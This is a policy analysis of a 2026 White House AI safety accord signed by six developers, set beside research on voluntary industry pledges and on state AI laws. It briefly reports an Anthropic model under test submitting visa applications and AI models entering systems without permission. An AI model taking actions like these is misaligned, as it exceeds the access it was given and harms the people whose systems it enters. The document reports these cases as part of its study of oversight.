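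Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, kept his distance from those calls. The idea for the accord came from a conversation he had at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing, according to an unnamed source in Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026). Zuckerberg pitched the accord at the dinner and then drafted it, according to the reports collected in Stan's *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Zuckerberg himself, however, told reporters that the companies' leaders had drawn up a list of principles together, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

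Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, announced the agreement on 29 September, before the text was public. When Axios asked for details, the White House replied, "Turn on TRUTH notifications", meaning alerts from Trump's social network. Trump then posted the document there, with a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

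Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, and the accord gives no reason. Both had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul and New Delhi pledges, so a general dislike of such pledges is unlikely to be why. Both also develop their own models, which the accord does not cover because the companies did not sign.

### The four layers

The text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out four layers of controls and audits. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives them almost in full:

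1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
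4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The words "as intended" matter most because the company decides what it intends. If a developer sets its monitoring to flag only attempts to break into banks, and the monitoring catches every one, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended even if the model is breaking into hospitals. Certification in private security has a similar weakness.

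The accord also does not include the Seoul promises to set risk thresholds and to withhold a model that exceeds them. All six signatories joined the Seoul pledge and have published safety frameworks, so an auditor could test each company against its own framework, but the accord does not require such a test.

One part of the first layer is stricter because it is a promise about a result. If a company's model breaks into somebody's computer, the company would struggle to argue that it kept the promise, even with good documentation.

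The second layer depends on how much power the internal team has. Companies have to "empower" it, but whether they had done so proved almost impossible to check under the 2023 commitments. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Executives had pushed for faster testing, according to company emails that Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. To solve this, an internal team would have needed the power to delay a release as well as report problems.

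The fourth layer is weaker at companies that one person controls. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on its board. Even a director with no other tie to the company may owe the seat to the executive whose decisions the committee reviews.

### "Morally binding" and the missing law

The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes Trump calling the accord "almost like a constitution". He also called it "morally binding". Asked about oversight, he predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake. The accord gives them few means to do so. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but no signatory has a right to inspect a rival's controls or read its audits. Johnson described the accord more accurately as a "statement of principles"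 and called its commitments voluntary.

The signatories also wrote that they are committed to the steps whether or not the law requires them, so they cannot argue, as the companies that signed in 2023 can, that a state law has released them. They added that it "may make sense" to codify the steps over time. That may make it awkward for the six companies to lobby against a bill that contains only these four steps, though they could reply that they wrote only "may".

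No such federal bill was close to passing. Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Newsweek, however, reported that competition with China was producing an unusually broad consensus in Congress on AI legislation, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

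Earlier that month the administration had been considering a regulator for AI. Constantin's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026) says that industry would run the regulator under both options being discussed, and that Zuckerberg had reportedly telephoned Trump about the proposal. Preempting regulation is therefore a plausible motive for the accord. But the threat of a strict federal law was already weak, and in the bargaining model a weak threat produces promises that demand little of companies. Public alarm about the hacking incidents and local opposition to data centres probably gave the companies as much reason to sign.

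### The task force and its dates

At the signing, Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By December the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, was its chair, and its vice chairs were Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael from the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief.

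The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It had already taken its first "action", after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The task force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reporting is not one of the accord's four layers, so within about two weeks of the ceremony officials were asking the companies for more than they had agreed to.

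On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, which it owns. The two sides agreed on the dates, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House published them that evening on one of its social media accounts. Stan lists five tasks.

| Date | What each company agreed to do | What the wording leaves open |
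|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether an existing team counts, and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor will examine, and by when |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far away the last date on the roadmap can be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who decides what the minimum is |
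| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board's independent committee for a first compliance review | Whether anyone outside will learn what the committee found |

The order of the tasks is slightly odd, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need standards for the auditor to apply. The board committees are also supposed to review compliance by the end of January, when an auditor hired in late December will have had about a month to work. At their first meetings, the committees may therefore have to rely mainly on what the company's own staff tell them.

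### What a checker would need to know

Checking the third layer requires knowing who counts as independent, but the accord does not define this or name any approved auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the criticism is fair. One of Desai's examples is a firm that reviews controls it helped to design. Since 2002, American law has generally barred a listed company's auditor from designing its financial information systems, because auditors should not review their own work. The accord has no equivalent rule.

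The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty. An accounting firm knows how to test whether staff follow a procedure, and a technical testing group knows how to make a model misbehave. Desai thinks a credible assessment needs both kinds of expertise, but a company can satisfy the accord by hiring either.

The accord also does not specify what the auditor may see. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so an auditor who can test only the finished product cannot assess all of it. The auditor would need training records, internal incident reports and probably access to unreleased models. Developers may have good reason to restrict that access, but they could at least publish a list of what they let the auditor examine.

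The board committee receives the audit reports, but the accord contains no promise to publish them, even though the four layers are meant to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Under the present wording, a customer might learn only that an auditor exists. A short public statement of the audit's scope, its main findings and anything the auditor could not examine would give customers much more information without exposing security flaws.

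Auditors also have no date by which they must finish, as Stan notes. A company could fully meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, then receive its first report two years later.

Missing a date carries no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Officials could still embarrass a company publicly, and Ferguson's position gives the follow-up some legal weight. A company would risk much less by admitting it was late than by falsely advertising an independent audit, which could bring a deception case from the FTC. The FTC has already subpoenaed two of the signatories.

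### How much the follow-up is worth

The best argument for the accord is speed. Congress was deadlocked, and the companies went from an idea at a dinner to a signed text in days. The 2023 commitments had no deadlines, and the Seoul companies had about nine months to produce a single document. The accord gives each company three tasks due within a month of the December meeting. Senior executives signed in their own names, so they cannot easily blame a subordinate if their company falls behind. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start".

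Trump defended self-policing by saying that AI models are complex and that it is "very hard" for outsiders to "get into" them. This is a weaker argument, because the external auditors in the third layer are outsiders too, and if the models are too complex for government inspectors, the auditors would have the same problem.

Critics object to the whole approach. Newsweek called morality perhaps the last word one might associate with American boardrooms. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, and the accord does nothing about that race. Amodei, who signed it, said the same day that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

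The White House also has a conflict of interest in following up. It announced the accord as a success, and a missed deadline would embarrass the president as well as the company. Officials may be tempted to accept a weak auditor or a roadmap with little detail. EITI's Board has faced a similar conflict, because it has had to suspend governments that sit among its own members, but it works from published rules and scores. The task force has published no comparable test for deciding whether a company has done what it promised.

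The task force could fix much of this without a new agreement, since it has already asked for incident reports beyond what the accord requires. It could ask each company to publish a page by 31 January with the auditor's name, any other business the company has with the auditor, the systems and records the auditor can examine, and the date of the first report. Outsiders could then compare the six pages, and a company that omitted an item would have to explain why.

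## Testing whether signing changes what companies do

Companies that sign a pledge usually differ from those that don't before anyone signs, so even if all six signatories of the White House accord meet their deadlines, that will not prove that the accord made them do it. Some companies sign because they are already careful and want credit for it. *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?* cites research in industrialised countries suggesting that some voluntary programmes achieve little because they mainly attract fairly clean plants. Other companies sign to hide a bad record. A simple comparison of signatories with other companies overstates a pledge's effect if it attracts careful companies and understates it if it attracts those with bad records.

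Most of the useful evidence concerns pollution in the United States. Since 1987 the law has required many factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not their owners have signed a pledge. Researchers can therefore see what non-signatories did, and what signatories did before they signed.

### A made-up pledge

Suppose some AI developers sign a pledge to publish safety test results before they release a model, and others do not. The invented figures below give the share of each group's releases for which the developer published the results beforehand.

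| | Year before the pledge | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Other developers | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Gap | 30 points | 30 points | 0 |

The organiser could announce that signatories publish results far more often than their rivals, or that they have improved by 20 points since signing. Both statements are true, and neither is evidence that the pledge worked. The other developers improved just as much without it, perhaps because large customers had started asking for test results. Economists correct for this with a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts one group's change from the other's:

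(80 − 60) − (50 − 30) = 0

The method assumes that without the pledge both groups would have changed by the same amount. This may be false if a signatory already publishes results for 95% of its releases, because it has little room to improve. A company that signs after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year even without the pledge. The method also fails if non-signatories copy the pledge out of embarrassment and improve as much as signatories, because the calculation then gives zero even though the pledge changed both groups.

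### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched a code called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt it. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, and members graded their own progress.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. So were large companies and well-known ones, judged by whether business students recognised their names.

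Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members accounted for most of the acceleration in that decline. After 1990 their yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. Members also improved more slowly on a second measure, which tracks companies relative to their peers. That result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they are more confident that the code brought no improvement than that it did harm.

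King and Lenox also suggest that the code may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, their comparison understates what the code achieved. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison than they were.

Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Defenders of Responsible Care answered that the industry had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security programme that outsiders verified.

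In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. To account for differences between companies that join and those that don't, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution.

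The same two researchers found almost the opposite for safety, estimating in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds. The two studies covered much the same plants, years and code. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A study of a technology pledge could easily miss such a difference if it measured only one kind of conduct.

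### ISO 14001

A plant that adopts ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, must set up a system for finding and correcting its environmental problems, and usually has an outside auditor check the system. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), examined 3,709 American plants, of which 151 were certified by December 2001. They looked at how much of 2000 and 2001 each plant had spent in breach of air pollution law.

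Before any correction, certified plants were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. But plants with middling records were the most likely to seek certification, so the researchers corrected for this by first estimating how likely each plant was to join. With this correction, the estimated effect of certification was about 25 fewer days in breach a year. Selection had hidden most of the benefit, the reverse of the made-up example.

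The result therefore depends heavily on the correction, which assumes that a plant's emissions affect its legal record only by affecting whether it joins. The study also counts a plant that received its certificate in late 2001 as certified for the whole two years, so some of the conduct it attributes to the standard came before the certificate. Preparing for an audit might explain part of that earlier conduct, but so might a manager who was already improving the plant.

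Another paper by the same researchers, *Covenants with weak swords*, also found that certified plants cut their emissions more than other plants. But a later study of companies that make vehicles and other transport equipment (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) found signs of a benefit for pollution released on site by large firms, but not for small firms or for waste sent elsewhere. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's own regulations are, so a result from the United States may not hold in other countries.

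### The UN Global Compact

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 large American companies from 2000 to 2010, only 42 of which joined the Compact. They used ratings sold to investors, which count a company's "strengths" and "concerns" on human rights and the environment. Strengths include recycling programmes and written human rights policies, while concerns include hazardous waste and labour scandals in the supply chain. They regard strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to remove, and cite earlier work in which concerns tracked actual pollution but strengths did not.

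Future members already had more strengths and more concerns than other companies before they joined. In a simple comparison, members scored 1.45 standard deviations worse on concerns. The gap fell to 0.71 in a difference-in-differences analysis, so about half of the apparent harm came from the kind of company that joined. The remaining differences were equivalent to roughly one extra strength and half an extra concern per member.

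Analysts may find more problems at member companies because joining a UN scheme leads them to look harder. The researchers tested this and found that members got more scrutiny of their strengths but not of their concerns. But the test could not allow for fixed differences between companies, and 42 members is a small group. The study gives good reason to doubt that the Compact reduced serious problems at large American companies. It is weaker evidence that joining made those problems worse, and it leaves out the thousands of smaller members in other countries.

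### The argument over 33/50

The 33/50 programme is the closest of these schemes to a hybrid pledge. In 1991 the EPA began asking chief executives by letter to cut their companies' releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels, by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It eventually invited more than 8,000 companies, and about 1,200 or 1,300 agreed. The EPA offered certificates and favourable publicity, and companies that declined, dropped out or missed the target faced no penalty.

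The agency declared success and reported that participants had cut their releases by 51% and other companies by 38% (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016, *Is there Life after Death?*). Even on these figures, companies that had promised nothing made cuts about three-quarters as large, in percentage terms, as participants did. The 1988 baseline also made the programme look more effective than it was, since more than a quarter of the decline between 1988 and 1995 had taken place by 1991, when the first letters went out. Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, were already being phased out under American law because they damage the ozone layer.

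Economists have argued since 1999 about the 13 points that remain. The first major study, by Khanna and Damon, credited the programme with significant cuts. In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued that the programme had attracted some of the worst polluters but their emissions were falling anyway. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the programme's effect disappears in the 2007 study once the analysis allows for changes over time.

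In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (2011), the same pair compared plants that had told the EPA they were taking part with others, owned by the same companies, that had not. Among 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies, those that had made their own commitment cut their releases no more than the rest. This shows that a plant's promise added nothing to its parent's. It is weaker evidence about whether the parent's promise mattered, because a chief executive who took the pledge seriously could have ordered cuts at every plant, and the comparison would then have found no difference.

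Hoang and colleagues compared participants with non-participants across about 20,000 plants and reached the opposite conclusion. Their highest estimate is that taking part reduced toxicity-weighted releases by 66% during the programme, with further cuts of 20% to 30% between 1996 and 2013. They also found reductions of up to 60% after 1995 in chemicals that the programme never covered.

The researchers attribute the later cuts to innovation, arguing that companies that redesign a process to meet a target do not change it back when the target expires. This is possible, and they found that participants adopted more techniques for preventing pollution at its source. But the large cuts in unrelated chemicals, long after the EPA had stopped handing out certificates, would also be expected if participants were already becoming cleaner before they joined. The research was a conference paper, and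 its size does not settle whether such companies were more likely to join.

The disagreement remains open even though the programme had a numerical target, a fixed baseline and compulsory data on everyone. Few technology pledges have any of these features.

### How much audits explain

| Scheme | Outside audits | Penalties | Estimated effect on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No | Expulsion possible, but never used by 2000 | Pollution no better, perhaps worse; fewer accidents |
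| ISO 14001 | Usually | Annual recertification, few other sanctions | About 25 fewer days a year in breach of air law |
| UN Global Compact, 2000–2010 | No | Delisting for missing reports | More good policies and more serious problems |
| 33/50 | No, but emissions reports were compulsory | None | Disputed, from nothing to a cut of 66% |

The pattern is consistent with the view that audits work. Regulators and plant managers repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that ISO 14001's outside auditors discouraged companies from neglecting their duties. Andrew King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, lists features that effective industry schemes tend to share, including pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, impartial evaluation and, often, third-party checks.

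Four schemes are too few to prove it, however, and the studies measured different things. Obeying air pollution law is less demanding than cutting pollution below what the law allows. Requiring an audit also affects which companies join, because it will put off those that expect to fail. And if the estimate is right, accidents fell under Responsible Care without any auditors.

A scheme that adds audits partway through provides a better test. Responsible Care did this in 2005, when it made outside certification compulsory. Berliner and Prakash cite an early version of a study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), which found that members began to pollute less than non-members after the change. That finding is tentative support at best, because the three economists revised the study before publishing it as *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*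 (2019), which uses data on 821 plants. Organisers would do well to copy the design, since a pledge that starts with self-reporting and adds audits later lets researchers compare the same companies under both rules.

### Oil and mining countries

Research on EITI shows that publishing information can do little to change the conditions it describes. EITI's members are governments, though, so this research can't show how companies respond to a pledge.

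EITI membership has had a fairly clear effect on disclosure, since many member countries had never before published what each oil or mining company paid them. Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala (2017) reviewed the research in *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* and concluded that EITI had done well at establishing itself and at setting a standard for publishing revenues. They found much less evidence that it had improved government or living standards. Membership does not fully explain disclosure, however, because the United States kept publishing much of its data after it left.

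Studies disagree about whether the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative reduces corruption and helps development. *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool and colleagues, 2016) examined the first 16 countries to reach full compliance, using data from 1996 to 2014. On most measures, these countries did no better after complying than before, and no better than other countries. *Breaking the resource curse* (Corrigan, 2014) found that membership softened some of the harm that resource wealth tends to do to incomes and the quality of government, but had little effect on corruption or democracy. *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe, 2017) found that membership seemed to protect mineral-rich countries from the rise in corruption they otherwise tended to suffer.

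These studies are hard to interpret partly because most rely on surveys of how corrupt people think a country is. A report that exposes missing payments could make a government look worse just as it becomes more honest. Governments also choose when to join. A new president who wants to fight corruption may sign up to EITI, replace the customs chief and reform the courts in the same year. With only a few dozen members to compare, researchers can't easily separate the effects of the three.

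### A review of 40 schemes

The broadest criticism of such schemes came from MSI Integrity, a non-profit set up to improve them. It grew out of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and spent about ten years studying multistakeholder initiatives. Its 2020 report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, covers 40 international initiatives that set human rights standards. The report assesses who governs them, how demanding their standards are, how they look for abuses, whether victims can get a remedy, and what evidence there is of results.

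Only five of the 40 schemes gave people affected by the companies' activities a place on their governing bodies, and none gave them a majority. MSI Integrity concluded that the schemes were not effective at holding companies to account or protecting people from abuse, and that governments should stop treating them as a substitute for regulation. It still thought them useful for building trust and for learning.

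Georg Kell, then head of the Global Compact, answered this kind of criticism in 2010. He said the Compact was a platform for dialogue and did not judge its members, and that it had deliberately kept its entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn. That is a fair reply to anyone who mistakes the Compact for a regulator, but it assumes that companies do learn, and Berliner and Prakash found little sign of this where change was expensive. They still recommended keeping the Compact and building something stricter on it.

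A more damaging objection is that MSI Integrity did not compare members with similar non-members. It examined how the schemes were designed and what evidence others had collected. It found little evidence of impact, but this does not show that there was none, and a defender can argue that members might have behaved worse without the schemes. The defender would have no data either, and the schemes are at fault for not having produced any after ten or twenty years.

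### Climate targets and private security

Research on climate promises helps explain why a company might sign a pledge and then do little. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies that had set themselves emissions targets for 2020. About 9% missed the target, and another 31% stopped mentioning it. Companies had gained better press coverage and environmental ratings when they announced their targets, but investors, the press and rating agencies did not noticeably punish those that failed. The companies had set these targets themselves, so nobody else was responsible for following up.

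Banks that made net-zero promises had a common framework, an alliance that the United Nations convened in 2021. *Business as Usual* (2024), by Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, uses detailed records of lending in the euro area to compare those banks with others. The banks that had made the promises did not cut lending to polluting industries any more than the rest, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets. The comparison was possible because the European Central Bank collects loan records from banks regardless of what they have signed.

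No published study seems to have tested whether joining the Voluntary Principles or ICoCA reduces violence by guards at mines or by private security companies. The schemes' public records are too incomplete to answer the question. A researcher could instead use a public database of violent incidents to compare mines whose owners joined with nearby mines whose owners did not, before and after the owners joined. Differences in reporting could still distort the comparison, because villagers near a member's mine may have more ways to make an incident known.

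### What a technology pledge would have to record

An organiser who wants to know whether a pledge works has to start collecting data before anyone signs. The baseline should begin at least two years before the negotiations become public, because companies may change their behaviour as soon as they expect to be asked to sign. For the 2026 White House accord, the baseline would start in the middle of 2024. Researchers can still recover some of this data from archived web pages, such as when each model was released and when its test results appeared. Other facts, such as how many staff had the power to delay a release, will be lost unless the companies kept records and agree to share them.

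The data must also cover companies that did not sign, preferably those that were invited and declined, since they resemble the signatories more closely than a random technology firm does. For 33/50, researchers could identify these companies from the EPA's invitation list. The nearest equivalents for the accord are Microsoft and Amazon, but both had made earlier pledges, so comparing them with the six signatories could show only what the accord added to earlier pledges.

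Voluntary reports are a poor source for any of this. Vidovic and Khanna cite research showing that American companies reported their greenhouse gas cuts selectively when they could choose what to disclose. The same measure has to come from every company, ideally because a law or a large customer requires it, or because outsiders can observe it for themselves. Reasonable candidates include:

- the number of days between a model's release and the publication of its safety tests;
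- whether an outside tester had access to the model before release, and for how long;
- the number of times a company's models entered other organisations' systems without permission;
- the time the company took to fix a reported flaw.

At least one measure should be hard for companies to improve. If a pledge leads companies to publish more policies but doesn't reduce break-ins, it has repeated the Global Compact's result. The scores that outsiders give AI companies for their published documents mostly capture conduct that is easier to improve. They also usually begin after the signing, so there are usually no earlier scores for comparison.

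The hardest problem is the small number of companies. King and Lenox had data on about 1,500, enough to average out a bad year at any one of them. With six signatories, a single company that raises its publication rate by 60 points for unrelated reasons lifts the group's average by 10. Counting each model release as an observation helps a little, since a developer may release a dozen in a year. Organisers can also introduce the duties in stages. If auditors can visit only three of the six companies in the first year, organisers could draw lots to choose them, then compare them with the other three before the second round of visits. This would test the effect of the audits, not of signing, and with six companies it could detect only a large effect. It would still be better evidence than most existing pledges have produced, and it would cost nothing beyond the audits.

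## Turning a pledge into law or a treaty

A government may try to make its pledge binding if it decides that the pledge has changed too little or has worked only for the companies that signed. Lawyers call this hardening, which means moving a norm from a voluntary text into a contract, a statute or a treaty. Contract conditions, such as those embassies set for security companies, bind only a government's own suppliers. Binding a whole industry takes a law. A legislature can copy the pledge's content into a statute, a regulator can recognise a code as a way of complying with an existing statute, or states can write the content into a treaty and pass laws to apply it to their companies.

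When governments turn a pledge into a treaty, the companies that signed the pledge do not become parties, because only states and international organisations can make treaties. Suppose Britain and South Korea turned the Seoul commitments into a treaty. Each would have a duty to the other to make companies publish safety frameworks, and each would probably need a new law to carry it out. OpenAI would have to obey the British law when it sold its models in Britain, whether or not it had signed the Seoul commitments. The United States would have no duties under the treaty unless it ratified it. Eleven of the 20 Seoul signatories are based in the United States and three in China, so a treaty without those two countries would leave out the home governments of most signatories.

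### Copying a pledge into a statute

The best-documented example of a pledge becoming law comes from oil and mining. In 2010 the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to make listed oil, gas and mining companies report their payments to governments. The SEC had to follow the guidelines of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), where practicable, in deciding which payments to include. A 2013 European Union directive required large companies to publish payments of €100,000 or more, project by project. According to its preamble, the reports should help resource-rich countries carry out EITI's principles. Canada passed a similar law in 2014. These laws bind companies directly, whereas EITI can suspend only countries.

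The American law also shows that turning a pledge into binding rules can take years after the vote. A court struck down the regulator's first rule in 2013, Congress cancelled the second in 2017, and the regulator adopted a weaker third rule only in December 2020.

The European Commission proposed the EU's regulation on terrorist content online in September 2018, eight months before the Christchurch Call, so the regulation did not originate with the Call. Adopted in 2021, it requires hosting services to remove terrorist material within an hour of an order from a national authority, publish reports on removals and let users complain about them. Companies that joined the Call had also promised reports and appeals. The regulation also applies to small platforms that never joined the Call, provided they offer their services in the EU.

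### Recognising a code

The EU took the second route with general-purpose AI. Its AI Act received final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments, so the Act's duties do not come from those commitments either. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it does not specify in detail how they should do so. The code of practice, published in July 2025, provides that detail.

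Independent experts wrote the code over eleven months, with comments from more than 1,000 participants. The European Commission treats its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, but a company that refuses to sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way and may face closer scrutiny, according to Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*. A company could avoid the Seoul commitments by not joining them, but one that refuses to sign the EU code is still bound by the Act.

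Deciding which companies the law covers has been harder. Prović notes that the drafters expected the strictest rules to apply to 5 to 15 companies at a time. The Act's initial threshold, 10²⁵ computing operations in training, would have covered about 33 models.

### What survived from Seoul

Three American states have copied parts of the voluntary system into law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month as New York's, but its main duties don't apply until 2028. Most of the duties below fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

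| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Adopt one and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy | Publish one and comply with it | Same, "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Risk thresholds | Set levels of intolerable risk and explain them | Set and justify risk tiers and tests for acceptable risk | Describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Same | Same |
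| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy if risks stay too high | Proceed only if risks are acceptable | No ban; describe how risk reviews affect release | Same | Same |
| Changes to the framework | Explain them in public | Keep a dated log with reasons | Publish them with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Theft of unreleased models | Use robust security controls | Use security measures | Describe security practices | Same | Same |
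| Outside checks | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Outside evaluation in some cases | Describe the use of third parties | Same | Same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Incident reports | None | Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

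The statutes improve on the Seoul pledge by using numerical thresholds to define which companies are covered, so a developer cannot decide for itself that its model is not at the frontier. They also set a deadline for publishing test results. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments no later than the day it releases the model. A delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break California law if the model met the size threshold.

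None of the three state laws includes the most important Seoul promise, to withhold a model that is too dangerous. California came close with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit. SB 53, by the same senator, instead requires companies to describe how they decide whether to release a model.

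A company can still create a binding limit for itself, because the state laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a framework promises not to release a model above some threshold, releasing such a model is illegal. But the company can rewrite the framework, as it can under the Seoul text. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, California's law was already in force, and it required the company only to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty to comply may also encourage vaguer frameworks, for the same reason that deception law encourages vague pledges.

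### How much of this came from the pledge

The Seoul commitments had some documented influence on the EU code. Prović, an AI Office officer writing in a personal capacity, describes the code as building directly on an international consensus that includes those commitments. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists international approaches among its drafting principles, as the AI Act requires. Neither source traces a particular clause to Seoul.

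California's legislators openly built on voluntary practice. They found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, states that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" and names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Seoul. The committee's analysis lists SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and a report by the governor's expert group as the bill's inspirations. Anthropic published its first framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the evidence suggests that company frameworks in general influenced the bill. Seoul may have helped by persuading more companies to write frameworks, but nobody has documented this.

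New York copied language from California's law, and by the time Illinois legislated, lawmakers were working from other states' statutes rather than from the pledge. The finding about voluntary frameworks in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's almost word for word, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the framework duties use the same language. Illinois modelled its law on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not open with any finding about voluntary practice.

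### Audits, fines and federal rules

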